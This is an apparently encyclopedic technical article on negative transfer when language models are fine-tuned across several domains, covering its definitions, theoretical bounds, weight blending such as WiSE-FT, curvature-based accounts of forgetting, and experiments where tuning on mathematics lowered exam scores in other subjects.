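# Negative transfer in multi-domain fine-tuning

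## What negative transfer means when one model serves many domains

Negative transfer is a loss of performance on one kind of input caused by training a model on other data. The term comes from transfer learning, the branch of machine learning that reuses what a model learned on one problem to improve on another. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) traces the study of negative transfer to a 2005 paper by Rosenstein and colleagues, who concluded that transfer can hurt performance when the tasks are too different.

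Today negative transfer comes up mostly with large language models. A company uses one general model for requests from many domains. A domain is a kind of input with its own data distribution, such as medical notes, contracts, support tickets or code. The general model does passably on all of them, but the company wants it to do better on some, so it trains the model further on examples from those. This often works, but it also often makes the model worse on another domain, and occasionally on the one the company was trying to improve.

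### Why organisations tune, and how

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. Reinforcement-learning methods such as GRPO instead reward answers that are better than the model's other answers to the same prompt.

*The market is finally making fine tuned models happen*, a post from the market-research firm Forrester, lists latency, the unpredictable cost of cloud models, and the value of a company's own data as commercial motives for fine-tuning. Thomson Reuters has a model trained on legal, tax and regulatory content, and the insurer Travelers has one for underwriting. Most such models start from open weights, which anyone can download and train. Hosted fine-tuning is becoming less available. OpenAI has been closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in steps, and since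 7 May 2026 organisations that had never tuned a model there have been unable to start.

Law or internal policy requires some companies to run their own models. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov et al., 2026) describes one such company, T-Tech, where data-residency rules force it to run its models on one finite pool of GPUs shared by more than 200 internal applications. Each team had picked its own model and nobody could retire the old ones, so the pool fragmented. The engineers tuned one open model, Qwen3-32B, to replace as many as possible, and six months after rollout it handled half the platform's traffic, 116 million requests a month. Most applications there don't last long enough to gather the traffic needed for a reliable live comparison, so a drop in quality in a small domain could easily go unnoticed.

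Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the general model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, called the adapter. To a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 32) and A (32 by 4,096), where 32 is the rank. The layer then computes (W + BA)x instead of Wx, up to a constant scaling factor on BA. Training changes only B and A, which together hold 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% of W. Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026), in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, used rank 32 on a model with seven billion parameters and trained about 84 million weights, 1.14% of the total. An organisation can store one such adapter per domain and swap them, which would be much harder with full copies of the model.

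### Three situations under one name

People use "negative transfer" for at least three different losses, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the simplest of the three cases, which we call in-domain loss, a model tuned on domain A does worse on A than the general model did. The word "transfer" fits this case loosely, since there is no second domain. Sood and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, to write meeting minutes, with a separate adapter for each of five collections of transcripts. Three of the collections had only 43 to 98 training meetings, and all three of those adapters scored below the untuned model on ROUGE-Lsum, which measures word overlap with human-written minutes from 0 to 1. On ELITR, a set of technical project meetings, the adapter scored 0.126 and the untuned model 0.389. Some outputs repeated a single sentence until they hit the length limit. The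 adapters were more likely undertrained than overfitted, because the loss on held-out meetings was still falling when training stopped after 15 to 35 updates. Overfitting, the textbook cause of in-domain loss, happens when a model fits the peculiarities of a small training set and its scores on new data from the same domain fall.

Cross-domain loss occurs when tuning a model on one domain harms its performance on another. Tsymboi and colleagues used GRPO to train three experts from a single checkpoint: one for general requests, one for instruction following and one for function calling (writing correctly formatted calls to outside software). The function-calling expert gained 8.6 points on a Russian test of function calling but lost 3.3 points, from 66.0 to 62.7, on the benchmark the company built to resemble its everyday production requests. They write that "other domains are largely unaffected",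 which is hard to reconcile with a drop of this size on that benchmark, though most of the other off-domain changes were smaller.

The loss of an ability during later training is usually called forgetting. It matters most when domains arrive in sequence, such as contracts in January and support tickets in March. The standard precaution is replay, which mixes data from earlier or other domains into the training data. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) compared sequential training over four domains with and without full replay, which reuses every earlier example. Without full replay, accuracy on earlier domains sometimes dropped at later stages.

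Adapters can still cause cross-domain loss when a request reaches the wrong one. An adapter that is active only for legal requests cannot harm support tickets, but the system has to recognise which requests are legal. In *KALAVAI* (2026), a study of fusing specialist models, each of three specialists performed worse than the base model on both of the other domains after training, so a misdirected request got a worse answer than the base model would have given.

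Joint-training loss occurs when a model trained on domains A and B together does worse on one of them than a model trained on that domain alone. The joint model may still beat the general model in every domain, so the loss is not obvious, but one domain has improved less than it could have. In *Transferability in Deep Learning*, Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022) expect this loss when the tasks are only weakly related. At T-Tech it was slight at the SFT stage. The joint model scored 0.787 on instruction following, against 0.798 for a model tuned on that alone, and it did better than the single-domain model on general requests.

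### Worse than what?

All three descriptions involve a comparison, but the baseline differs. It can be the general model or a single-domain expert, which is a model tuned by the same recipe on only that domain's data. In the older literature, it is often a model trained from scratch on the target domain.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, put the comparison into a formula. Let S be data from a source domain, T data from the target domain, and A a training algorithm that turns data into a model. Let R be the risk, the expected error of a model on new examples from the target domain. The negative transfer gap is

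R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T))

where ∅ means that the algorithm gets no source data. Because R measures error, a positive gap means that the source data did harm.

The same algorithm A appears on both sides because only then can the difference be attributed to the source data S. If we instead compared the best possible algorithm with source data against the best possible algorithm without it, negative transfer could never occur, because the first algorithm could always ignore the source data and do the same as the second. If we compared one particular algorithm with the best target-only method, a poor algorithm that ignores S entirely would count as a case of negative transfer.

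Whether source data helps or hurts depends on how strong the target-only baseline is. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier on product photos from Amazon and tested it on photos from a digital camera. They had distorted 30% of the Amazon images and given 30% of them random labels. With no labels for the camera photos, the source data raised accuracy by 37.3 percentage points over the target-only baseline. With labels for 10% of the camera training photos, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points, but with 30% it lowered accuracy by 6.5 points and with 50% by 12.1. The classifier's accuracy rose from 40.9% to 77.6% as labels were added, but the target-only baseline improved faster.

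Zhang and colleagues point out that the gap is not always computable, for instance when the target domain has no labels. Language models add a problem of cost. Jiang and colleagues carry the formula over to pre-trained models and keep training from scratch as the baseline, but hardly anyone will train a 32-billion-parameter model from nothing on one company's tickets to find out what it would have scored. Recent studies therefore mostly use the general model or the single-domain expert, and the two can disagree. The meeting study has the scores to show it, here for four of its five domains (ROUGE-Lsum; the joint model saw equal amounts of text from every domain):

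| Domain | General model | Single-domain expert | Joint model | Joint minus general | Joint minus expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI (academic meetings) | 0.325 | 0.210 | 0.445 | +0.120 | +0.235 |
| ELITR (project meetings) | 0.389 | 0.126 | 0.367 | −0.022 | +0.241 |
| EuroParlMin (parliament) | 0.330 | 0.564 | 0.547 | +0.217 | −0.017 |
| MeetingBank (city councils) | 0.220 | 0.703 | 0.648 | +0.428 | −0.055 |

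On MeetingBank the joint model beats the general model but does worse than the expert, so it shows negative transfer only against the expert. On ELITR the reverse is true, although the joint model's shortfall against the general model is tiny, and it is slightly ahead on a second metric, BERTScore. The expert read 20.4 million tokens of MeetingBank text in each pass through its data, while the joint model read only 6.4 million. A joint model trained on a mixture proportional to the size of each collection, with roughly 15 million MeetingBank tokens, scored 0.694. Most of the 0.055 gap to the expert on MeetingBank therefore looks like the result of missing MeetingBank data, not damage from the other four domains. Wang's formula rules out this confusion by keeping T the same on both sides.

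Whether T-Tech's function-calling expert improved also depends on the baseline. It scores 62.7 on production requests, which is 3.3 points below the checkpoint it started from and 3.2 points above the original Qwen3-32B. The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to release an update needs to compare it with the model now in use, while someone deciding whether to merge two models into one needs to compare the merged model with the experts.

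### The transfer matrix

With several domains, a transfer matrix helps show all the changes in score. Each row is a training domain, each column is a test domain, and each cell gives the points gained or lost relative to the general model. The numbers below are invented.

| Tuned on ↓ / tested on → | Medicine | Law | Support tickets | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +8 | +1 | −3 | +2 |
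| Law | +2 | +7 | −3 | +2 |
| Support tickets | +2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

The top row shows that tuning on medicine raised medicine by eight points and law by one, but lowered support tickets by three. The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds each model's result in its own domain, so the −1 at the bottom right is an in-domain loss. The other cells show how tuning on one domain affected another, and the two −3s are cross-domain losses. The table does not show joint-training loss, which would require adding a row for the joint model and comparing it with the diagonal.

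All three row averages are positive, so a team that reported only the average could ship any of the three models as an improvement. But every value in the support-ticket column is negative, so the people who answer tickets get a worse model in every case. Weighting the average by traffic would make this harder to see if tickets were a small share of requests.

An average over domains can rise while some domains get worse. In the meeting study, the five single-domain adapters together beat the untuned model on the plain average over domains (0.397 against 0.340) and by far more on the average over meetings (0.647 against 0.252), but scores fell in three of the five domains. The forgetting score in *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) is also an average, taken over the changes on all benchmarks outside the training domain, so small gains on some benchmarks can hide a large loss on another. Non-degradation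 is therefore defined for each domain separately, and requires that an update lower no domain's score by more than a stated tolerance.

### Losses inside a gain

A domain's score is also an average over its examples, so it can improve even when the new model gets many examples wrong that the old model got right. Each such example is called a negative flip.

Meftah, Semmar and colleagues (2021) made an early count of such losses in *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units*. They trained small neural networks to label words in news text, then fine-tuned them on tweets. One task, chunking, divides a sentence into noun phrases, verb phrases and so on by tagging every word. Its tweet dataset, TChunk, had only 10,652 training tokens, while the news data had about 212,000. For comparison, they trained the same network from scratch on the tweets alone.

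The fine-tuned model reached 90.7% accuracy on the validation tweets, against 87.8% for the model trained from scratch. Meftah and colleagues defined positive transfer as the share of tokens that only the fine-tuned model got right, and negative transfer as the share that only the from-scratch model got right. Positive transfer was about 4.7% and negative transfer about 1.7%, for a net gain of about 3%. On the 2,242 validation tokens, that is roughly 105 corrections and 38 new mistakes. By the formula of Wang and colleagues, there was no negative transfer, because the fine-tuned model was more accurate overall. Meftah and colleagues called the 1.7% hidden negative transfer, a phrase from their workshop paper of two months earlier, *On the Hidden Negative Transfer in Sequential Transfer Learning for Domain Adaptation*.

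Their baseline was a model trained from scratch, not an older version in use, so these errors are negative flips only by analogy, though they are counted the same way. The news data can't be blamed for every word that the baseline tagged correctly and the fine-tuned model got wrong, because two from-scratch runs with different random seeds would also disagree on some words. But the mistakes they list, across several tagging tasks, follow a pattern that suggests the news data as a cause. Inside a news sentence a capital letter nearly always marks a name, and the fine-tuned models tagged "Night" and "Award" as proper nouns. They also tagged the "'s" of "How's it going" as a possessive and made errors on "wont" and "id", written without apostrophes. If the evaluation had treated capitalised words as a separate domain, the result for that domain might well have been negative.

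## Theory: why a fine-tuned model can do worse

The taggers of Meftah and colleagues made errors because tweets differ from news text. The oldest theory of transfer uses the distance between two such domains to bound the error of a model trained on one and used on the other. It cannot explain why a model gets worse in the domain it was tuned on. The usual explanation for that is statistical, based on how little data most domains have. Damage to a domain absent from the tuning data is easiest to understand from the shape of that domain's loss around the general model's weights.

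### Distance between domains

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the classic bound for classifiers that answer yes or no, such as spam filters. Call the domain with the training data S and the domain where the model will work T. For a classifier h, let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the share of examples it gets wrong in each. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

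for every h in a chosen class, for instance all linear classifiers over word counts.

The distance d depends only on the inputs, not on the labels. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some fraction of inputs from S and some fraction of inputs from T. The largest gap between these two fractions, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½d, so ½d lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, on S plus on T, that any single classifier in the class can achieve. Suppose one office treats newsletters as spam and another wants to read them. Any single filter gets each newsletter wrong for one of the offices, so λ is large even if they receive identical mail.

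To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint classifier. On T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement on T is at most ½d above their rate on S. On S they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these terms gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ, where λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

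A large distance allows negative transfer but doesn't predict it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general model gets 20% of contract questions and 15% of ticket questions wrong, and that ½d = 0.30 and λ = 0.05. Tuning on contracts cuts the contract error to 5%, which lowers the upper bound on ticket error from 0.55 to 0.40. The true ticket error could still fall to 10% or rise to 35%, since both satisfy the inequality. Negative transfer is a difference in error between the tuned and general models, but the formula bounds the error of only one classifier at a time. Swapping S and T also gives a lower bound, ε_T(h) ≥ ε_S(h) − ½d − λ, but here it is below zero.

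The cap itself is usually too high to use. Estimating d from samples adds a term for sampling error,

4√((2D·log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′)

where m′ is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, D is the VC dimension (a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is) and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews of five kinds of product, with linear classifiers for which D = 1,601 and with 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. The sampling term then comes to about 9, in a formula for an error rate that cannot exceed 1. They left it out of their calculations, and even so the distance from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews was well above one half, the error of guessing at random. For a network with billions of weights the term would be far larger. The ranking of domains did hold up: the more easily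 a simple classifier could tell two kinds of review apart, the more error resulted from training on one and testing on the other.

λ is harder still to pin down, because it depends on labels in T. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate it would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) comes to much the same view of later bounds of this kind. Nor is λ a fixed property of two domains once a network learns its own features. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) recalls a case where training a network to make two domains look alike gave features with a much higher joint error than those of an ordinary pre-trained network. The distance had shrunk and λ had grown. Fine-tuning changes a model's features too, so it can move both terms.

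Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a mixture of S and T, which is relevant to joint-training loss. Their bound for the mixture has one part that shrinks as examples accumulate and another, proportional to the weight on S, that doesn't. Once T has more than D/A² examples, where A is roughly ½d + λ, the best weight on S is therefore zero, however much data S has. With D = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values they chose to resemble the review data, this threshold is about 3,130 examples. In Wang and colleagues' image classifier, distorted product photos likewise helped while the camera domain had few labels and hurt once it had more.

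### Small samples

A fine-tuned model can do worse than the general model in its own domain because its parameters depend on which examples were sampled for tuning. Let θ be the best value of some parameter for the domain. The general model has a fixed value g, so its error is b = g − θ. A tuned model has the value f, and its error e = f − θ varies across random training samples of the same size, with mean zero and variance v. The expected squared error is b² for the general model and v for the tuned one, so tuning helps only where b² exceeds v.

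The following table uses invented numbers for illustration. The five domains have equally small datasets, so v = 0.03 in each, but the general model starts out better in some than in others.

| Domain | General model (b²) | Tuned model (v) | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.030 | −0.060 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.030 | −0.020 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.030 | +0.010 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.030 | +0.020 |
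| 5 | 0.005 | 0.030 | +0.025 |
| Mean | 0.035 | 0.030 | −0.005 |

Fine-tuning lowers mean error by a seventh but raises error in three of the five domains, those where the general model was already good. In domain 5, error rises to six times its previous level. More data would help, since variance usually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, but domain 5 would need six times as many to match the general model.

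A result on object detection, the task of finding and naming things in images, fits this pattern. In *Losing the name before the box* (2026), a pre-trained detector scored 74.20 out of 100 on 20 classes of object from the Pascal VOC photo collection. After fine-tuning on 185 images from the collection, it scored 55.30. The tuned detector had memorised its training images, scoring 99.21 on them, but so had a detector tuned on another dataset of the same size (99.75), and fine-tuning improved that one. Overfitting alone therefore doesn't explain the drop. Similar amounts of noise would explain the memorising in both cases, and the difference between them is probably b², because Pascal VOC consists of ordinary photos of things like cars and dogs, which a general detector already handles well.

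The condition b² > v assumes squared error and tuning that removes all of the bias, and real tuning often breaks these assumptions. The undertrained adapters of Sood and colleagues probably had leftover bias as well as noise. Example answers that differ from what users want also add bias, which more data of the same kind won't remove. The argument covers one domain at a time, so a team can't use it to predict how tuning on contracts will affect performance on tickets.

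### Blending the old and new weights

The general model errs consistently and the tuned model errs randomly, so a mixture of the two can beat both. Put weight a on the tuned model and 1 − a on the general one. The blend misses by (1 − a)b + ae. Squaring and averaging over samples removes the cross term, because e averages to zero, and leaves

error(a) = (1 − a)²b² + a²v

Setting the derivative, −2(1 − a)b² + 2av, to zero gives the best weight,

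a = b²/(b² + v)

and an error of b²v/(b² + v), which is smaller than b² and smaller than v. For the five domains above:

| Domain | Best a | Error at best a | Error at a = 0.5 | General model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.0300 | 0.0900 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.0188 | 0.0200 | 0.0500 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.0120 | 0.0125 | 0.0200 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.0075 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.0043 | 0.0088 | 0.0050 |

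With the right weight for each domain, no domain gets worse and the mean error is 0.013. A 50/50 blend in every domain does almost as well on average (0.016), but domain 4 does not improve and domain 5 still gets worse.

In practice, b² is unknown. A team can observe the gap between its tuned and general models, f − g, but the square of that gap is on average b² + v, because the gap includes the tuned model's noise. In domain 4 it averages 0.04, while b² is only 0.01. Using 0.04 for b² would set a to 0.57 instead of 0.25 and give the blend an error of 0.0116, worse than using the general model alone. Subtracting v from the squared gap corrects the estimate on average, but the gap from a single tuning run varies around its true value of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the noise is normally distributed, the gap has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. Blending matters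 most in small domains, which also have the least data for choosing the weight.

The same problem arises in A/B testing, when a company wants to improve a noisy new estimate with biased results from older experiments. Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, derive the best weight for that case, which reduces to the formula above when the biased estimate has no noise. They prove that borrowing from the older experiments always helps if the biases and variances are known. When they have to estimate the biases, the weights can overfit, and borrowing can make the estimate worse if the biases are large. They therefore propose a gate that borrows from older experiments only if a statistical test indicates that the bias is small. Otherwise, the gate uses only the new estimate, which corresponds to the tuned model. A company that wants never to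 do worse than its general model would need a gate that defaults to the general model instead.

*Data enriched linear regression* (2013) uses the James-Stein result to get around the unknown bias. With at least three parameters, shrinking a small-sample estimate towards a large-sample one lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. This guarantee doesn't cover the quantity that matters here, because estimates of individual parameters can still get worse and the comparison is again with the small-sample estimate, and so with the tuned model.

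Blending can at most halve the error of the better of its two ingredients, and it does so when b² = v. *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compares one model trained on everyone's data with a separate model for each data owner. With m domains of n examples each, the shared model's error is of order 1/(mn) + R², where R² measures how far the domains' ideal parameters lie from their average, and the separate models' error is of order 1/n. For ten domains of 500 examples, the two errors are equal when R² is around 0.002. The paper proves that no method beats the better of these two by more than a constant factor when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), which a neural network's loss is not. It suggests training both and deploying whichever has the lower test error. Blending's possible gain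 is consistent with the theorem because two is a constant factor, but halving the error would still be valuable in practice.

Neural networks pose a further difficulty because their output is not linear in their weights. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives one that does no better than a random network. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found that averaging works when one network is a fine-tuned copy of the other, since accuracy then stays high along the straight line between them. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes as usual and then uses the weights (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, where θ₀ is the general model and θ₁ the tuned one. The result is a single model, so it needs no extra compute at run time.

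Wortsman and colleagues tested the blend mainly on CLIP, an image model that learned from captioned pictures on the web. On seven common datasets, the blend was 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the fine-tuned model on the data that model was tuned for. On six further test sets with shifted data, such as satellite images from other regions, the half-and-half blend (α = 0.5) was 1.7 to 23.2 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model, and it lost at most 0.3 points on the original data. They recommend α = 0.5 when no better value is known.

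Later work mostly supports this. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model tuned on one set of bird photos scored 91.1 on that set and 71.6 on a second set it had not trained on, while the half-and-half blend scored 91.5 and 82.3. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied the method to language models that solve maths problems. Reinforcement learning from a blended model reached higher accuracy with less data than GRPO runs from an early or late SFT checkpoint.

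Loss can also rise and then fall along the straight line between the two endpoints. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) describes this in a multimodal model trained in successive phases. By the seventh phase, a fixed blend had a loss of 3.66, and tuning the single blending weight lowered it only to 3.49. Using a separate weight for every tensor (a block of the network's parameters) raised a retrieval score by 0.076 over the fixed blend, compared with 0.006 for the single tuned weight. So WiSE-FT is likely to work well after one round of fine-tuning, but this is less certain after many.

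### Overadaptation in language models

If the tuned model's error is partly noise, blending it with the general model should help even in the domain it was tuned for. Hao, Pan and colleagues tested this on language models in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2025) and called the effect overadaptation. They tuned three open models on Dolly, a dataset of instructions with example answers, and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Besides plain fine-tuning, they tried two penalties, one on the size of the weights and one on their distance from the general model's weights. They blended each penalised model with the general one.

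| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty on weight size | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| The same, blended | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Penalty on distance | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| The same, blended | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

The blend scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.29 points. Five runs of one Llama configuration with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.06, so the smallest gain could be luck, but gains in all six comparisons are unlikely to be. With LoRA, blending raised the Llama score from 5.83 to 5.99 and very slightly improved results on two tests of general knowledge and common sense. Plain fine-tuning quickly got worse with more passes through the data.

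The table has no row for the untuned models, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning or blending beat the general model. "Its own domain" is also a loose description, since Dolly and MT-Bench both involve following instructions but have different authors and styles. Hao and colleagues chose the blending weight from nine values using 600 validation conversations that GPT-4 wrote to resemble the test. A company with 80 labelled tickets would not have that much validation data.

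Their theory replaces the language model with linear regression in which the parameters outnumber the training examples. Pre-training on one task gives the general weights. Fine-tuning on a second task moves those weights just far enough to fit its noisy examples exactly, which stands for training with no early stopping. The true parameters of the two tasks share a common part and differ by a random offset. With weight τ on the tuned model, the blend's expected error on the second task works out, after some rearranging, to approximately

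c + (1 − τ)²b² + τ²v

This is the earlier formula plus a constant c. The constant is the error from directions in parameter space that the tuning examples give no information about, where tuning doesn't improve on the general model. The term b² grows with the offset between the tasks, and v grows with the noise in the tuning data. If the data have any noise, the slope at τ = 1 is 2v, which is positive, so reducing τ slightly from full tuning lowers the error. The main theorem extends this result to fine-tuning with a mild penalty and holds with high probability for any τ between the best value and 1.

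The theorem is of limited use to a company worried about negative transfer, for two reasons. First, Hao and colleagues assume conditions under which the tuned model already beats the general model on the second task, so tuning can't make the model worse on the task it was tuned for. Second, blending reduces forgetting in this theory but doesn't eliminate it. On the first task, the blend's extra error is about τ² times the tuned model's, so a half-and-half blend has about a quarter of the extra error. The general model's own error there is still far smaller than the blend's.

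### Harm to another domain

The same square appears in a more general argument about what tuning on contracts does to tickets. Let L be the loss on tickets, θ the general model's weights and Δ the change that tuning makes to them. For a small change,

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient of the ticket loss (its slope in each direction) and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which holds the curvature. If the general model has converged on tickets, g is close to zero and only the curvature term is left.

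Suppose a model has two weights, and the ticket loss has curvature 100 along one and 1 along the other. A step of length 0.1 along the first raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. A step of the same length along the second raises it by ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005, a hundred times less, so how far the weights have moved is a poor guide to how much the model has forgotten. The ticket loss depends only on where the weights end up, not on the method that moved them, and *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) uses this to compare training with and without backpropagation. An equal blend of the old and new weights halves the step, which cuts the increase in loss to a quarter in either direction.

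*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh et al., 2020) uses the expansion to show that forgetting is at most ½ × the largest curvature × the squared length of the step. Forgetting reaches this bound only if the step points along the steepest direction, which a random step in a large model mostly misses. With 1,000 directions, ten of curvature 100 and the rest of curvature 1, a random step of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.01 on average, while the bound is 0.5. But fine-tuning steps are not random, and training on a domain that relies on the same weights as tickets may move the model along the steep directions.

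One experiment tested the idea on small networks that learned to read handwritten digits and then learned a second version with the pixels scrambled differently. Some networks had training settings, such as dropout, that favour flat, low-curvature solutions. On the experiment's measure, forgetting of the first task averaged 1.6 with those settings for both tasks, 4.8 with them for the first only, 12.5 for the second only, and 19.4 for neither. The settings for the first task mattered more, as the bound would suggest, but those for the second mattered too. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) reports that forgetting varied a great deal with the choice of second task even when the first stayed the same, so curvature at the starting point is only part of the explanation.

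The assumption of a zero gradient is the most doubtful one for a general model. *PLATE* (2026) adopts it for well-trained models, and it is reasonable when the old task was the last thing the model learned. But a model that serves many domains is a compromise between them and may not be at the minimum of any one domain's loss. If the ticket loss has a slope of 1, a step of 0.1 straight uphill raises it by 0.1, and the same step downhill lowers it by 0.1. Either change is twenty times the effect of the flat direction above. At a minimum, no small step lowers the loss, so with g = 0 the formula can produce negative transfer but never positive transfer.

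With a gradient, it can produce both. One training step on contracts moves the weights by −η·g_C, where g_C is the gradient of the contract loss and η the learning rate, and so changes the ticket loss by approximately

−η(g_C · g) + ½η²(g_Cᵀ H g_C)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the first term is negative and the step also improves performance on tickets, unless it is long enough for the curvature term to outweigh the first. If the gradients conflict, both terms usually make performance on tickets worse.

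In practice, the main obstacle is estimating H. A model with seven billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ second derivatives, and estimating any of them takes data from the domain that might get hurt, which the team may not have. The largest curvature can be estimated on its own, and *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) does this from 50 training examples. The expansion also holds only near the starting weights. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that it can be arbitrarily bad for a large step in a nonlinear model, but defend it because large networks tend to have smooth, almost bowl-shaped losses around their minima.

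Repeated updates make the approximation even less reliable, and testing each update separately would miss part of their combined damage. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) expands the loss over a series of updates and finds cross terms between each new step and the sum of the earlier ones. One step of 0.1 along the flat direction raises the loss by 0.005, but ten such steps add up to a step of length 1 and raise it by 0.5, as much as the single step along the steep direction. The tenth update alone adds 0.095, nineteen times as much as the first, although both move the weights the same distance.

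## Experiments that tune on one domain and test on others

Theory does not settle whether tuning on one domain will help or hurt a model's performance on another. The direct way to find out is to tune a model on one domain and test it on others, which fills in one row of the transfer matrix. Researchers have done this with exam subjects, recordings of crying babies, customer requests and logic puzzles. The share of their results that were losses ranged from a fifth to nine tenths.

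### Tuning on mathematics

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, tuned three open models on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They tested each model before and after tuning on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. The table gives the change in percentage points for every subject except the catch-all "other".

| Subject | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
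|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | −11.97 | −9.80 | −9.29 |
| Chemistry | −5.39 | −6.36 | −0.62 |
| Physics | −5.70 | −5.24 | −0.54 |
| Computer science | −0.97 | −4.88 | −3.66 |
| Business | −0.12 | −4.43 | −1.27 |
| Law | −3.72 | −0.19 | −1.73 |
| Health | −1.10 | −2.93 | −1.47 |
| Philosophy | −2.61 | −2.40 | 0 |
| Economics | −0.95 | −2.61 | −0.71 |
| Mathematics | −0.89 | −2.89 | +1.41 |
| Psychology | −0.63 | −0.37 | −0.05 |
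| History | −0.26 | +0.26 | −0.79 |
| Biology | −0.42 | +1.53 | −0.56 |

Of the 39 changes, 35 are losses, and Llama's score fell in every subject. Many of the small changes mean little, since one answer in a subject with 400 questions changes the score by a quarter of a point. But 20 losses and only two gains exceed one point.

Performance fell most in engineering in all three models, followed on average by chemistry, physics and computer science. These subjects are the closest to mathematics, so a theory based on the distance between domains would predict the smallest losses there. The curvature argument fits better, since subjects that involve calculation probably rely on the same weights as mathematics.

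Even in mathematics, the choice of test determines whether the diagonal entry of the matrix shows an in-domain gain or loss. Qwen's accuracy on Math-LightEval, a separate set of mathematics problems, rose from 74.7% to 81.3%, while its score on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro fell by 2.9 points.

### Predicting the size of the loss

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which domains would suffer from fine-tuning, using only the untuned model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as a type of mathematical statement.

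The forecast assumes that showing a model examples in its prompt changes its features in much the same way as training on them. The researchers put two LIMO solutions before another LIMO problem in the prompt and recorded the 100 features that changed most compared with the problem alone. In Qwen, 57 of these were also among the 100 that changed most in real tuning. Then, for each exam subject, they put five worked examples in the prompt and measured how strongly the same 100 features responded. If the response is strong, the forecast is that tuning on LIMO will change the subject's score a lot.

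This forecast's correlation with the size of the actual change was 0.77 to 0.81 across the three models. It was 0.77 when Qwen was tuned on code and 0.71 when it was tuned on dialogues about men's mental health. Simpler forecasts did worse. The similarity between a subject's activations and those of the training data had a correlation of only 0.11 with the change, and a comparison of Qwen's activations before and after tuning had a correlation of 0.61.

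These correlations probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers computed them on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which they could pick only after seeing the results, and leaving out the middle of a range usually raises a correlation. Engineering also changed more than twice as much as any other subject in Llama and Gemma, so a forecast that gets engineering right can produce a high correlation even if it ranks the other subjects badly.

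The forecast also gives only the size of a change in score, not its direction. Zhang and colleagues left out the sign because nearly every score fell in their experiments, but where some domains gain, a large predicted change could be a gain or a loss. The forecast failed for GRPO because examples in the prompt were a poor guide to the features that reinforcement learning would change. When the researchers used the features that had actually changed, which they knew only after training, the correlation was strong again.

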